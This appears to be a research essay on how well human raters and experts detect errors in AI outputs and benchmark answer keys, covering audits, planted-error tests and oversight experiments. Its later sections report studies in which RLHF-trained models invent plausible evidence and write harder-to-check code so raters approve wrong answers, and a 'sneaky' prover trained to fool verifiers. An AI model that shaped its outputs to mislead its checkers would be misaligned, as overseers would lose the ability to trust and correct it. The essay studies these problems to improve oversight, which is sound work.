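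An answer can conflict with published papers and still be correct. Papers conflict with each other, and the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) deliberately included questions that draw on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search may not confirm. The organisers also say that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the listed options, and that some outside reviewers instead looked for sources that would settle an open-ended version.

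The organisers responded with their own review of a biology, chemistry and health subset. They used several reviewers, let each question's author reply to objections, and found an expert disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, if they had counted every question that even one expert objected to. In several cases, one reviewer confirmed the answer using a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed.

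So some of the objections were mistaken, and a single expert's verdict on a question like this isn't reliable enough to serve as ground truth. But I would not treat 18% as the corrected value of 29%. Authors' replies can show that a disputed answer was right, but they don't reveal wrong answers that nobody disputed. Authors may also be better at defending their answers than reviewers are at challenging them.

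For the benchmark as a whole, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI recruited students from leading US universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. Organisers, authors and auditors discussed each flagged error until they agreed. After revising or removing questions with similar problems, the organisers repeated this with another 200 questions and estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4%.

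### Rechecking all 2,500 questions

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, reviewed the whole benchmark. Outside experts judged each item's question, answer and rationale separately. The team also had several frontier models attempt each question eight times and compared their answers with the official one. The team's own experts then weighed this evidence. When a question looked repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections and another group of experts decided between them.

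Zhai and colleagues certified 641 questions unchanged and 1,170 after revision, and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions affected only the rationale, which plays no part in scoring, so these counts do not mean that three-quarters of HLE is wrong. They changed the question or the answer in 624 cases, or 25% of the benchmark, including some repairs to notation. If all the uncertain items also had a defective question or answer, the share would be 53%.

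Some errors took much more expertise to find than others. In one chemistry question, the stated masses of a protein and a lipid couldn't add up to the stated total, which anyone could discover by doing the arithmetic. Another question was about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often a model that plays both roles should accept its own drafts. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, because they took the question to be about the algorithm and not the hardware. That seems the better reading, but an engineer who had seen real systems reject their own drafts could reasonably defend the original answer.

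This second kind of dispute was more common in some fields than others. Among the questions that failed the first check, the experts could usually decide whether the answers in mathematics and in biology and medicine were right, and they judged 35–40% of those answers wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they certified only about a third of the answers and left many of the rest uncertain.

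The 689 uncertain questions, 28% of the benchmark, are the closest these audits come to a count of what experts could not verify. This figure probably overstates the limits of expertise. Zhai and colleagues focused their repairs on mathematics, the sciences and computer science, and often classed questions from other fields as uncertain because their correctness was harder to establish. More specialists might have resolved many of them.

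After the corrections, GPT-5.2's score on the text-only questions whose wording or answer changed rose from 14% to 52%, and the other six models gained between 30 and 40 points. Arbitrary corrections would be unlikely to raise scores this much. However, the experts had seen models' answers before they decided on the corrections. If those answers influenced them, the new answers could include some mistakes that several models share, and part of the gain would come from the experts deferring to the models.

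### Why questions that models fail have more wrong answers

HLE's organisers kept questions that frontier models got wrong, as judged by the contributor's answer. This filter selects difficult questions, but also questions whose official answer is mistaken, because a model that answers those correctly is marked wrong. According to Ríos, the high error rate appears to come from this filter. FutureHouse also blamed the incentives. The organisers offered a $500,000 prize pool, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship for anyone whose question they accepted. Contributors could qualify for these rewards only with questions that the models got wrong.

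The effect is easy to calculate. Let $e$ be the share of submitted questions with a wrong official answer, and let $m$ be the share of the remaining questions that models answer correctly. If models always fail the questions with wrong answers, then after filtering the share with wrong answers is

$$\frac{e}{e+(1-e)(1-m)}.$$

The filter removed questions that models answered as the contributor had, so questions with wrong answers were more likely to survive it. About 13,000 of 70,000 submissions to Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) survived, or 19%, so filtering could have multiplied the error rate by as much as 5.4. If contributors were wrong 3% of the time, 16% of the surviving questions would have wrong answers. If they were wrong 5% of the time, 27% would. These are upper estimates because models sometimes reproduce a wrong answer, and because the 70,000 attempts may include repeated tries at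 the same question. Human review should also have removed some errors later. Still, the audited error rates are compatible with contributors being right about 95% of the time.

The problem gets worse as models improve. With the same 3% of wrong answers, if the models used for filtering could answer 95% of the sound questions, 38% of the answers in the filtered set would be wrong. A developer who trained only on cases where raters disagreed with a very good model would concentrate the raters' mistakes in the same way.

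Errors in a benchmark's answer key also limit what a high score can mean. If 15% of the key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 85%, and a model could reach 95% only by reproducing many of the question writers' mistakes.

### Errors in sets that experts had vetted

Selecting questions that models fail doesn't explain every high error rate. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes FrontierMath as a set of original mathematics problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. In June 2026, Epoch released a version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338.

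That 42% covers all 350 original problems, not just the ones that models failed. Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 research-level problems (38%) and 128 of the other 300 (43%), so the errors weren't concentrated in the hardest problems. The figure isn't exactly a rate of wrong answers, because Epoch could have corrected a problem's wording without changing its answer.

A May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a thorough human review. Apparently, people could confirm many errors once the AI-assisted review had pointed them out, even though the original vetting had missed them. This is mildly encouraging for RLHF because it suggests that raters with AI help can verify some outputs they would otherwise misjudge.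 It gives no reassurance about errors that the AI-assisted review also missed.

SWE-bench Verified tests human screening more directly, because OpenAI built it to remove faulty problems. The original SWE-bench (2023) took real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model is given the report and the unrepaired code, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. Some tests check that the bug is gone, and others check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. Many of the tests were unfair. Some required details that were missing from the bug report, and some accepted only one of several reasonable solutions.

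In 2024 OpenAI had experienced software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three judging each one independently, and kept 500. In 2026 it had at least six engineers review each of the 138 of these that its o3 model had persistently failed over 64 runs. OpenAI concluded in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions.

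59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, so at least 16% of all 500 had faulty tests even if the other 362 had none. The 59.4% rate can't be extended to the whole benchmark, because problems that models persistently fail are more likely to have unfair tests, just as questions that passed HLE's filter were more likely to have wrong answers.

The 2024 screening caught at most 94% of the faulty problems. It discarded 1,199 problems, and if all of them were faulty, it caught 1,199 of at least 1,281. The true rate is lower if OpenAI discarded any sound problems or if the 362 unaudited problems contain more faults. The 94% limit is for three engineers combined, and one rater working alone would probably do worse.

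### From wrong answers to rater accuracy

None of these error rates is a false-acceptance rate, which would be the fraction of wrong answers that the original reviewers approved. HLE's published accounts give the faults that remained, but not how many wrong answers the reviewers rejected. If a quarter of the final answers are wrong, the reviewers may have rejected most of the wrong answers submitted or hardly any.

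The reviewers also had different tasks. HLE's reviewers didn't have to check rationales in full, so a wrong answer there often means that nobody tried to verify it. The SWE-bench engineers were looking for exactly the kind of fault that the later audit found, so their misses are stronger evidence of a limit on human checking. FrontierMath falls somewhere between the two, since Epoch describes the problems as vetted but doesn't say on the same page how long reviewers spent on each.

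Wrong answers in HLE came from human specialists who believed them or wanted a prize, and reviewers had to catch these errors, often with a rationale written by the same specialist. A model's errors may be easier to catch, for instance if it invents a source, or harder, if it has learned to write explanations that specialists find convincing. Neither HLE nor FrontierMath was designed to measure this difference.

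The audits show that a specialist's approval is weaker evidence than it looks on hard technical questions, and that more effort makes it stronger. HLE's organisers overturned some objections by adding reviewers, and Zhai and colleagues certified over 1,800 questions with several rounds of checking. A rater with half an hour per output can't check that thoroughly.

Another limitation of OpenAI's audit is that it examined only problems that o3 failed. It could therefore find tests that reject correct code, but not tests that accepted broken code every time o3 tried the problem. Tests of the second kind do more damage in training because they reward the model for broken code.

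## Planted errors

A researcher who plants errors in the outputs raters check knows how many wrong outputs the raters saw. Audits of answer keys don't provide that number.

### How the method works

To plant an error, a researcher takes a real output, such as a program or a paragraph from a report, introduces a mistake, and records it. The researcher then puts the edited output, unmarked, into a rater's queue among ordinary work. The share of planted errors that raters catch is their detection rate. The researcher also includes outputs known to be correct, to measure how often raters flag them as wrong (the false-alarm rate).

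Edits don't always produce the intended mistake. For FindTheFlaws, a collection that includes planted and natural errors, Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 corrupt 187 worked solutions to problems in mathematics, science and related subjects. After reviewing the results by hand, they kept 95, four of which still reached the right final answer by coincidence. They could check corrupted computer programs more strictly, by running each one and keeping only those that failed a test.

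Certifying the correct outputs is even harder. One known mistake is enough to show that an output is wrong, but somebody has to check all of an output to show that it is correct. Researchers can save effort by using short, simple claims as the correct items, but raters will probably reject fewer of those than of ordinary correct work.

The researcher also has to decide whether a rater who rejects an output for the wrong reason has caught the planted error. Asking raters to say what is wrong shows why they rejected the output, but someone must then judge whether their description matches the planted error.

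### From flagged outputs to the true error rate

Once researchers know the detection rate $d$ and the false-alarm rate $f$, they can estimate how many ordinary outputs are wrong. Let $e$ be the true share of wrong outputs and $q$ the share that raters flag. Some flags are caught errors and the rest are false alarms, so

$$q = e\,d + (1-e)f, \qquad e = \frac{q-f}{d-f}.$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

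Suppose raters flag 160 of 1,000 outputs, and planted items show that they catch 60% of errors ($d = 0.6$) and wrongly flag 10% of correct outputs ($f = 0.1$). The error rate is then $e = (0.16 - 0.1)/(0.6 - 0.1) = 0.12$, so 120 outputs are wrong. The raters caught 72 of these and missed 48, and they also flagged 88 of the 880 correct outputs. Although they missed 40% of the errors, they flagged a larger share of outputs (16%) than were wrong (12%). In RLHF, those verdicts would penalise 88 correct outputs and reward 48 wrong ones. The formula gives only totals, so it doesn't show which 48 outputs the raters wrongly approved.

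The estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate when errors are uncommon. If the researcher measured $f = 0.1$ on 100 correct items, sampling error alone would put the plausible range at about 0.04 to 0.16. As $f$ rises across that range, the estimated share of wrong outputs falls from 21% to zero. A test with many planted errors and few correct items can therefore measure detection well but leave the overall error rate almost unknown.

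### Bugs inserted into ChatGPT's code

OpenAI tried the method on its own raters in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). It paid contractors to put subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if reporting it in a code review. The contractors also ran an AI critic on the altered code and were asked to make sure it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. A second contractor then reviewed the code, and other contractors judged whether the review had mentioned the planted bug.

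The reviewers came from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers for training. Few raters work in conditions as good as theirs. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult reference manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per item.

Ordinary ChatGPT and OpenAI's code critic, CriticGPT, both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues show the human catch rate only as a bar on a chart and don't state the number, though it may be the most direct measurement of a frontier developer's own raters. The contractors had screened the bugs to be hard for an AI critic, so the comparison wasn't tilted against people. CriticGPT had been trained on bugs inserted in the same way, but ordinary ChatGPT beat the reviewers without that training.

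McAleese and colleagues attribute most of the human shortfall to three causes. The most important was that reviewers made few comments. Reviewers also sometimes didn't know a particular software library, and some of the bugs were hard to spot. If the first cause does matter most, a developer could raise the detection rate somewhat by requiring longer reviews from the same people.

Some reviewers instead started from a draft that CriticGPT had written, and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. They wrote much more comprehensive reviews than unaided people did. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than it did but more than unaided people. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own, so they seem to have helped mostly by removing false alarms. The final reviews probably seldom included errors that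 CriticGPT had missed.

### False claims hidden in research reports

A code reviewer can run the program, but someone checking a research report has to search the literature. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how well specialists check such reports. They recruited PhD students in fields such as control theory, public health and environmental engineering, each with a first-author publication in the relevant area. Each student wrote six research questions. Three AI systems (from OpenAI, Google and an open-source project) answered them with long reports, and the student chose the three they felt most confident checking. The test set has 15 reports, which implies only five specialists at three reports each.

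The specialists judged about 40 sentences per report, and 143 of the sentences were hidden tests. Huang and colleagues had altered 120 real sentences to make them false, imitating mistakes they had found in earlier AI reports. One alteration swapped the findings of two papers. Another changed about one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. A third made perseverance the primary factor in language learners' listening scores, when the original sentence called it one of several. The other 23 test sentences were true, narrow statements with citations, which an AI model and then a person had checked. The specialists knew that the work contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

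They judged 87 of the 143 test claims correctly (60.8%). About 84% of the claims were false, so someone who rejected every claim would have done much better.

The specialists labeled each claim supported, inconclusive or contradictory. Huang and colleagues merge the last two labels into "unsupported" when they score AI fact-checkers, and they describe the planted claims simply as unsupported. They probably scored the specialists with two labels as well, though they don't say so outright. If they used all three, some of the specialists' mistakes might only be disagreements over whether a false claim was contradicted or merely lacked support.

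With two labels, the overall score limits what the detection rate could be. If the specialists judged all 23 true claims correctly, they caught 64 of the 120 false ones, or 53%. If they wrongly rejected every true claim, they caught 87 of the false ones, or 72.5%. So they missed between 33 and 56 of the planted falsehoods in reports they had picked from their own fields.

Specialists would probably be right about more of the claims in AI research reports than the 60.8% measured here. Excluding the 120 planted falsehoods, 27% of the claims were finally labelled unsupported. If specialists catch 56% of false claims and reject 13% of true ones, which is consistent with the 60.8%, they would be right about 79% of claims in a set where 27% are unsupported. The 27% is probably too high for whole reports, because the sample favoured important claims and ones that an AI checker had already doubted.

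Lack of time explains some of the misses. The whole project took just over 400 hours of expert work. Even if nearly all of that went to the test reports, the experts spent only about 25 minutes per claim in the unaided round, and Huang and colleagues say that a difficult claim can take hours. Narrow expertise also matters. In the pilot study, specialists working slightly outside their subfield were slower and less reliable. When they were second annotators, they often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

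### Experts auditing AI verdicts

The specialists then reviewed the same claims in three more rounds. In each round, an AI agent gave its verdicts with reasons, and where it disagreed with a specialist, the specialist decided whether to change their answer. The specialists didn't know how good the agent was and had been warned that both they and the agent could be wrong. The agent got stronger each round, and the specialists' accuracy on the test claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

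Huang and colleagues report how often the specialists followed the agent. The results below are from the first audit round, with percentages converted into numbers of claims.

| Specialist's original verdict | Agent's verdict | Claims | Specialist right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

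The specialists accepted the agent's correction in 32 of the 40 cases where they needed it, and rejected its bad advice in 19 of 23. The agent alone was right on 104 claims (73%) and the specialists alone on 87, but after the audit the specialists were right on 115, so they were weighing the agent's reasons and not just copying its verdicts.

The specialists corrected none of the 16 claims that they and the agents had both got wrong, mostly because of the procedure. When a specialist and an agent both accept a false claim, no dispute arises, so nobody looks again. This kind of AI help can therefore correct only mistakes that the AI doesn't share. In this round the specialists' and agents' mistakes were nearly unrelated, since independent mistakes would have produced about 15 shared errors. Raters and a model trained on raters' judgments might share many more mistakes.

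It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the agents. The specialists returned to the same claims each time, and no comparison group spent the extra time rechecking disputed claims without an agent's reasons. The published scores also combine true and false claims, and because 84% of the claims were false, specialists could raise their scores just by becoming more suspicious. The specialists did catch more false claims. To get 130 claims right in the last round, they must have caught at least 107 of the 120 false ones, compared with at most 87 when working alone. But they could also have rejected as many as 13 of the 23 true claims.

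The audits that produced that improvement took about half as much expert time as the original unaided checking. When the specialists later saw each test claim with an explanation of how it had been made, they agreed with the intended verdict on 99.3% of the claims. So they could understand the planted errors but had trouble finding them.

### Detection rates in other fields

Detection varies far more in FindTheFlaws, where Recchia and colleagues gave people several kinds of material with errors from different sources. GPT-4 planted the bugs in the Python programs. Models wrote the arguments about law, surgery and Lojban (an invented language with strict grammar) after being told to defend a given answer, which was wrong half the time. The medical exam answers contain GPT-4's unprompted mistakes.

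| Material | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Named the right error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python programs | 98% | 1% | not measured |
| Surgery, by sentence | 90% | 9% | 85% |
| Lojban, by sentence | 87% | 1% | 87% |
| Law, by sentence | 82% | 4% | 59% |
| Medical exam answers | 44% | 8% | 34% |

The figures for surgery come from a majority vote of three clinicians and are based on only 39 flawed sentences. The sentence-level figures also make performance look somewhat better than it is, because Recchia and colleagues left out sentences on which the original expert reviewers disagreed.

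The programmers probably did so well because they had to back each judgment with test cases, which they couldn't do by skimming. Those who judged a program wrong had to supply a test case that it failed, and those who judged it right had to supply four that it passed.

Clinicians had no such test for a diagnosis. They could search the web and took a median of 29 minutes per question, but in the measured baseline a single clinician approved more than half of the wrong answers. The clinician's overall accuracy was 58%, compared with 72% for rejecting every answer. The questions were unusually hard because Recchia and colleagues mostly chose ones that GPT-4 had got wrong. But the result might have been worse if they had not also removed 97 questions on which neither of two clinicians had agreed with the official answer.

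The last column of the table gives a stricter measure. Legal reviewers rejected 82% of the flawed sentences, but described the same problem as the expert annotation in only 59%. Some of this gap is probably noise, because an AI model judged whether the descriptions matched, and two lawyers can describe a bad sentence differently and both be right. In another test, programmers read arguments that reached the correct verdict on a program but misdescribed its fault. They identified the argument's error 26% of the time. People seem to examine reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

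Biro and colleagues (2025) gave physicians a much more routine task, reviewing AI-drafted patient messages that contained planted errors. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). They caught objective errors and omissions at about the same rate.

That similarity is surprising, because an omission leaves nothing in the text to check. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which discusses AI-drafted legal documents, argues that the only way to find a missing authority or fact is to redo the work that the AI was supposed to save. Perhaps the physicians knew what a good reply should contain and noticed when part of it was absent, or perhaps they read so quickly that the type of error hardly mattered. Most planted-error tests can't show which explanation is right because they don't include omissions. In the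 DeepFact study, for instance, raters judged sentences that were in the report, so they couldn't object to a missing one.

### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

The correction formula assumes that raters catch natural errors as often as planted ones. In the earlier example, suppose raters catch 60% of planted errors but only 40% of natural ones. Then 200 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong instead of 120, and the raters missed 120 of them instead of 48. If natural errors are easier to catch, the formula overestimates the number of wrong outputs.

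McAleese and colleagues compared their planted bugs with natural bugs from ChatGPT's code and found the planted ones harder to catch and more severe. But the comparison included only natural bugs that a rater had already caught, which left out the hardest ones. It therefore doesn't show whether the planted bugs were harder to catch than natural bugs in general.

"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" also used CriticGPT to look for natural errors in ChatGPT training data that one rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in hand. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers.

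The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, so it does not necessarily mean a fourfold increase in detection. If CriticGPT did so for a quarter of the answers, both methods would have found problems in 6% of the total. Some reviewers may also have believed in faults that CriticGPT invented. Still, McAleese and colleagues count hundreds of real errors that raters had approved and that went into ChatGPT's training data. Most of these tasks did not involve code.

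A smaller experiment in the same paper used natural errors with an independent ground truth. Contractors saw two AI-written solutions to a programming-contest problem, one that had passed the official tests and one that had failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the working one without running either. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and AI critiques made no significant difference. Testing only with planted bugs would have made the critic seem much more helpful to raters.

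Editing can also leave traces. A model that makes a mistake early in a calculation usually carries it through to the end, whereas a number that someone changes afterwards may no longer match the total below it. McAleese and colleagues tested for obvious traces by training other models to distinguish altered from unaltered code. Small models struggled, which suggests that the bugs weren't detectable from superficial features. In the DeepFact study, two of the three published examples of altered sentences lack a web link that the original had. The missing link might have made a specialist suspicious, or just removed the quickest way to check the claim.

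A deeper problem is that whoever plants an error has to understand it, so the test can't include mistakes that no available expert would recognise. For frontier models, those are the mistakes that matter most. Planted errors also aren't shaped by RLHF, which selects for model errors that raters miss. Screening planted bugs against an AI critic doesn't reproduce that selection, because people and AI critics can have different blind spots. Recchia and colleagues suggest producing the errors with models trained to evade detection. Those errors would be closer to the ones that worry people, but someone would still need to confirm that each one was an error.

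### Errors that seldom occur

Most of these tests contain far more errors than ordinary work does, which probably changes how people check. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes a well-documented "prevalence effect", in which people looking for something rare answer "no" more often and miss more of it. Raters who see the same mix of work can also develop the same bias. Their mistakes then become correlated, and a majority vote no longer removes them.

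The effect makes it hard to tell whether a model is improving. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on human review of AI output, points out that an institution sees only the errors its reviewers catch. With $V$ outputs, an error probability of $p$ and a detection rate of $d$, reviewers catch $Vpd$ errors and miss $Vp(1-d)$. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 100 errors and reviewers catch 60. A better model makes only 50 errors, but the reviewers grow less vigilant and catch only 30% of them, or 15. Because they catch a quarter as many errors as before, the model appears to have improved greatly, but the number of missed errors has fallen only from 40 to 35.

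Checking less when errors are rare can be reasonable if checking takes effort. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed AI-written financial summaries with planted errors, and it too looked up more figures when told that errors were more common. But checking less still makes the training data less accurate.

FindTheFlaws offers weak evidence of the same thing in people. Recchia and colleagues didn't tell the clinicians until the last 170 medical questions that the model was right on only about 20% of such questions. One clinician then agreed with the model less often (58% of the time, down from 69%) and with the official answers more often (58%, up from 46%). The other clinicians didn't change, and the questions differed before and after the warning.

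Planting errors can change what raters expect. In the DeepFact study, the hidden tests raised the share of unsupported claims from 27% to about 40%, and the specialists knew that tests were present. They may well have been more suspicious than someone reading such a report at work. If so, their detection and false-alarm rates would both be higher than in ordinary use.

Using test rates on ordinary work can even produce an impossible estimate. Suppose raters have $d = 0.6$ and $f = 0.1$ in an error-heavy test, but on ordinary work, where 5% of outputs are wrong, their rates fall to $d = 0.4$ and $f = 0.03$. They will then flag about 4.9% of ordinary outputs, and the formula with the test rates gives an error share of minus 10%. A researcher can see that a negative share is wrong, but a smaller mismatch in the rates would give a wrong estimate that looks believable.

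The obvious remedy is to plant errors about as rarely as they naturally occur, but this takes a lot of labour. Measuring a detection rate to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 100 planted errors. At one error in every 20 outputs, raters would have to review 2,000 outputs. If each review took 50 minutes, as in OpenAI's study, they would need nearly 1,700 hours to measure the detection rate for one kind of output and one group of raters.

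## Experiments that compare human verdicts with known answers

Planted errors may differ from the mistakes a model makes by itself. To study the model's own mistakes, an experimenter can give it tasks with known answers and ask people to judge its unaltered outputs.

This design requires tasks whose answers are already known, which favours exam questions, school mathematics and programs that come with tests. A careful rater with enough time could often work out those answers too, and raters would then make few mistakes. Experimenters therefore hold raters back by imposing a time limit, withholding a source or recruiting people from outside the field. They hope that a hurried person judging a modest model resembles an expert judging a model more capable than they are. The analogy is imperfect because more time can make a hurried rater a good one but may not help the expert.

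### Training a model for approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used this design to test whether RLHF makes a model's outputs harder to judge. They compared the outputs of two small models, each with about seven billion parameters, before and after RLHF.

One model answered questions about passages that would take perhaps 15 minutes to read. It had to pick one of two answers and argue for it. Several people with no time limit had already established the right answer. The other model wrote Python programs for contest-style problems. Each problem had an average of 34 official tests, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

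Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers to the reading questions. They could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run each one on tests they wrote themselves. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and Wen and colleagues had used a trial round to drop people who were careless or simply agreed with the model.

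| Task and source of reward in training | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts | False-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

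The models' correctness hardly changed in any of the three settings. The false-acceptance rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, raters were wrong more than half the time after the model was trained. In the last row, approval and wrong verdicts rose by almost the same amount. Since correctness was nearly flat, almost all of the additional approvals went to wrong programs.

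Raters tried at least as hard after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions in both cases. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few gullible raters can't account for the result.

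The raters' explanations show how training changed the models' answers. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, so raters could tell it was wrong. After training, it defended the same answer throughout and invented more plausible evidence. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so raters relied on their own tests instead of reading the code. For one problem, its program passed every test a rater wrote but only 27% of the official ones. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the official tests, but its cleaner layout let raters find the error.

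### Whether ordinary RLHF would do the same

Three minutes is short for a passage of that length. Wen and colleagues reply that developers often use feedback from anonymous users who may spend about a minute on each judgment. That fairly describes voting on a public website, but the OpenAI contractors who looked for planted bugs took about 50 minutes per item.

The programming experiment also used no human feedback during training. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest official tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study checked programs with only 2.4 simple tests on average. The rule approximated human raters well, since its verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one rater and another. The raters' verdicts matched the two easy tests more closely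 than they matched actual correctness, where the correlation was only 0.49.

A more serious objection concerns the reading questions. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran the training with the original code. The reward again rose while accuracy slipped, but the trained model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time. The code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens (word fragments), although the stories averaged about 5,000. The reward model received none of the story. When they had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, it classified 86–88% of the questions as no longer answerable.

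Under those conditions the model usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the model could earn more reward only by arguing better. Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with a newer model, gave it and the reward model the full stories, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, it learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.

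According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team regards the limited information as a deliberate feature, because real judges don't have time to check long articles either. This defence is only partly convincing. The human raters were hurried, but they had the story, so a reward model without it was a poorer judge than the people it stood in for. A developer would also normally let the model read the text it has to answer questions about.

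Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human part of the study, so nobody knows how often raters would approve the remaining wrong answers from their more accurate model, which could be just as convincing. For programming, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that the limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but they did not retrain the model.

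The measurements of the raters are still valid despite the bugs. People who had the passage approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers from the trained models. The replication undermines the claim that standard RLHF would produce such answers by default. The original setup may still resemble one situation that matters for frontier models, in which the model can't do the task, the rater can't check the answer, and training can only improve the model's argument.

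### Training for correctness and for legibility

Wen and colleagues also trained versions of both models on correctness instead of approval. Correctness rose, and the false-acceptance rate increased much less than it had with training on approval. On the reading questions, the model's arguments were generally unconvincing and tended to leave raters unsure. Training that rewards only correct answers doesn't encourage persuasion, but it doesn't encourage clear explanations either.

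Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI studied this second problem in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems, rewarding it only for the right final answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions from different stages of a model's training were correct. The contractors had 45 seconds per solution and couldn't use scratch paper, a calculator or the internet. They saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions and gave almost 16,000 verdicts. They could reliably judge solutions written before this training, but were slower and less accurate on later ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't solve reliably,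 where a check would be most useful.

Some of that drop must come from the time limit, since longer solutions take longer to read. Given a few minutes and a pencil, most adults could solve a grade-school problem themselves and compare answers. The result matters more as a warning about harder problems, where raters depend on the model's explanation.

Kirchner and colleagues trained a large model to convince a much smaller one, the verifier, so that the large model's solutions would stay readable. They wanted the verifier to accept correct solutions from a helpful model and to reject incorrect ones, even those that a similar model produces to fool it. The rejection requirement is far stricter than a high detection rate on ordinary errors, because it covers errors chosen to get past the verifier.

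In each round of training, the verifier first learned to score solutions by how likely they were to be correct. The large model was then trained in two roles. In both, it earned reward for solutions that the verifier scored highly, but the solutions had to be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the "sneaky" role. The next verifier trained on examples that included these solutions, so it could learn to recognise tricks that had worked on the previous one.

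Over the rounds, the helpful solutions became correct more often, and the contractors judged them faster and more accurately. By the end, people could check these solutions as well as they could check those from before training, and the model solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the version trained only for correctness, and Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. The contractors' improvement surprised them because the training had used a small model, not people, as the checker.

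In a pilot study, ten contractors also judged the sneaky solutions, and their accuracy fell from round to round. This is weak evidence, as Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge, because the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month and may have become tired or changed how they worked. Still, a method that teaches a model to write subtly wrong solutions that fool a small checker could also teach it to fool people.

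Legibility training can't be applied directly to work that nobody can verify, because the large model and the verifier that checks it both learn from problems with known answers. The results also depended on the verifier's size, measured by training compute. In the main runs, the verifier was up to about a thousand times smaller than the large model. A verifier ten times smaller than that made training unstable, and one as large as the model it checked led to strong but hard-to-read solutions.

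### Raters who defer to the model

A rater can look accurate without checking much. Suppose a rater knows the answers to 30% of a set of two-option questions and accepts whatever the model says on the rest. If the model is right 75% of the time on familiar and unfamiliar questions alike, the pair will be right on

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.75 = 82.5\%$$

of them. The rater working alone and guessing would get 65%, so the pair does better than either member. But the rater catches only the errors on familiar questions, which make up 30% of the total. Now replace the model with one that is right 95% of the time and makes mistakes only on questions the rater doesn't know. The rater's accuracy rises to 95%, and the detection rate drops to zero.

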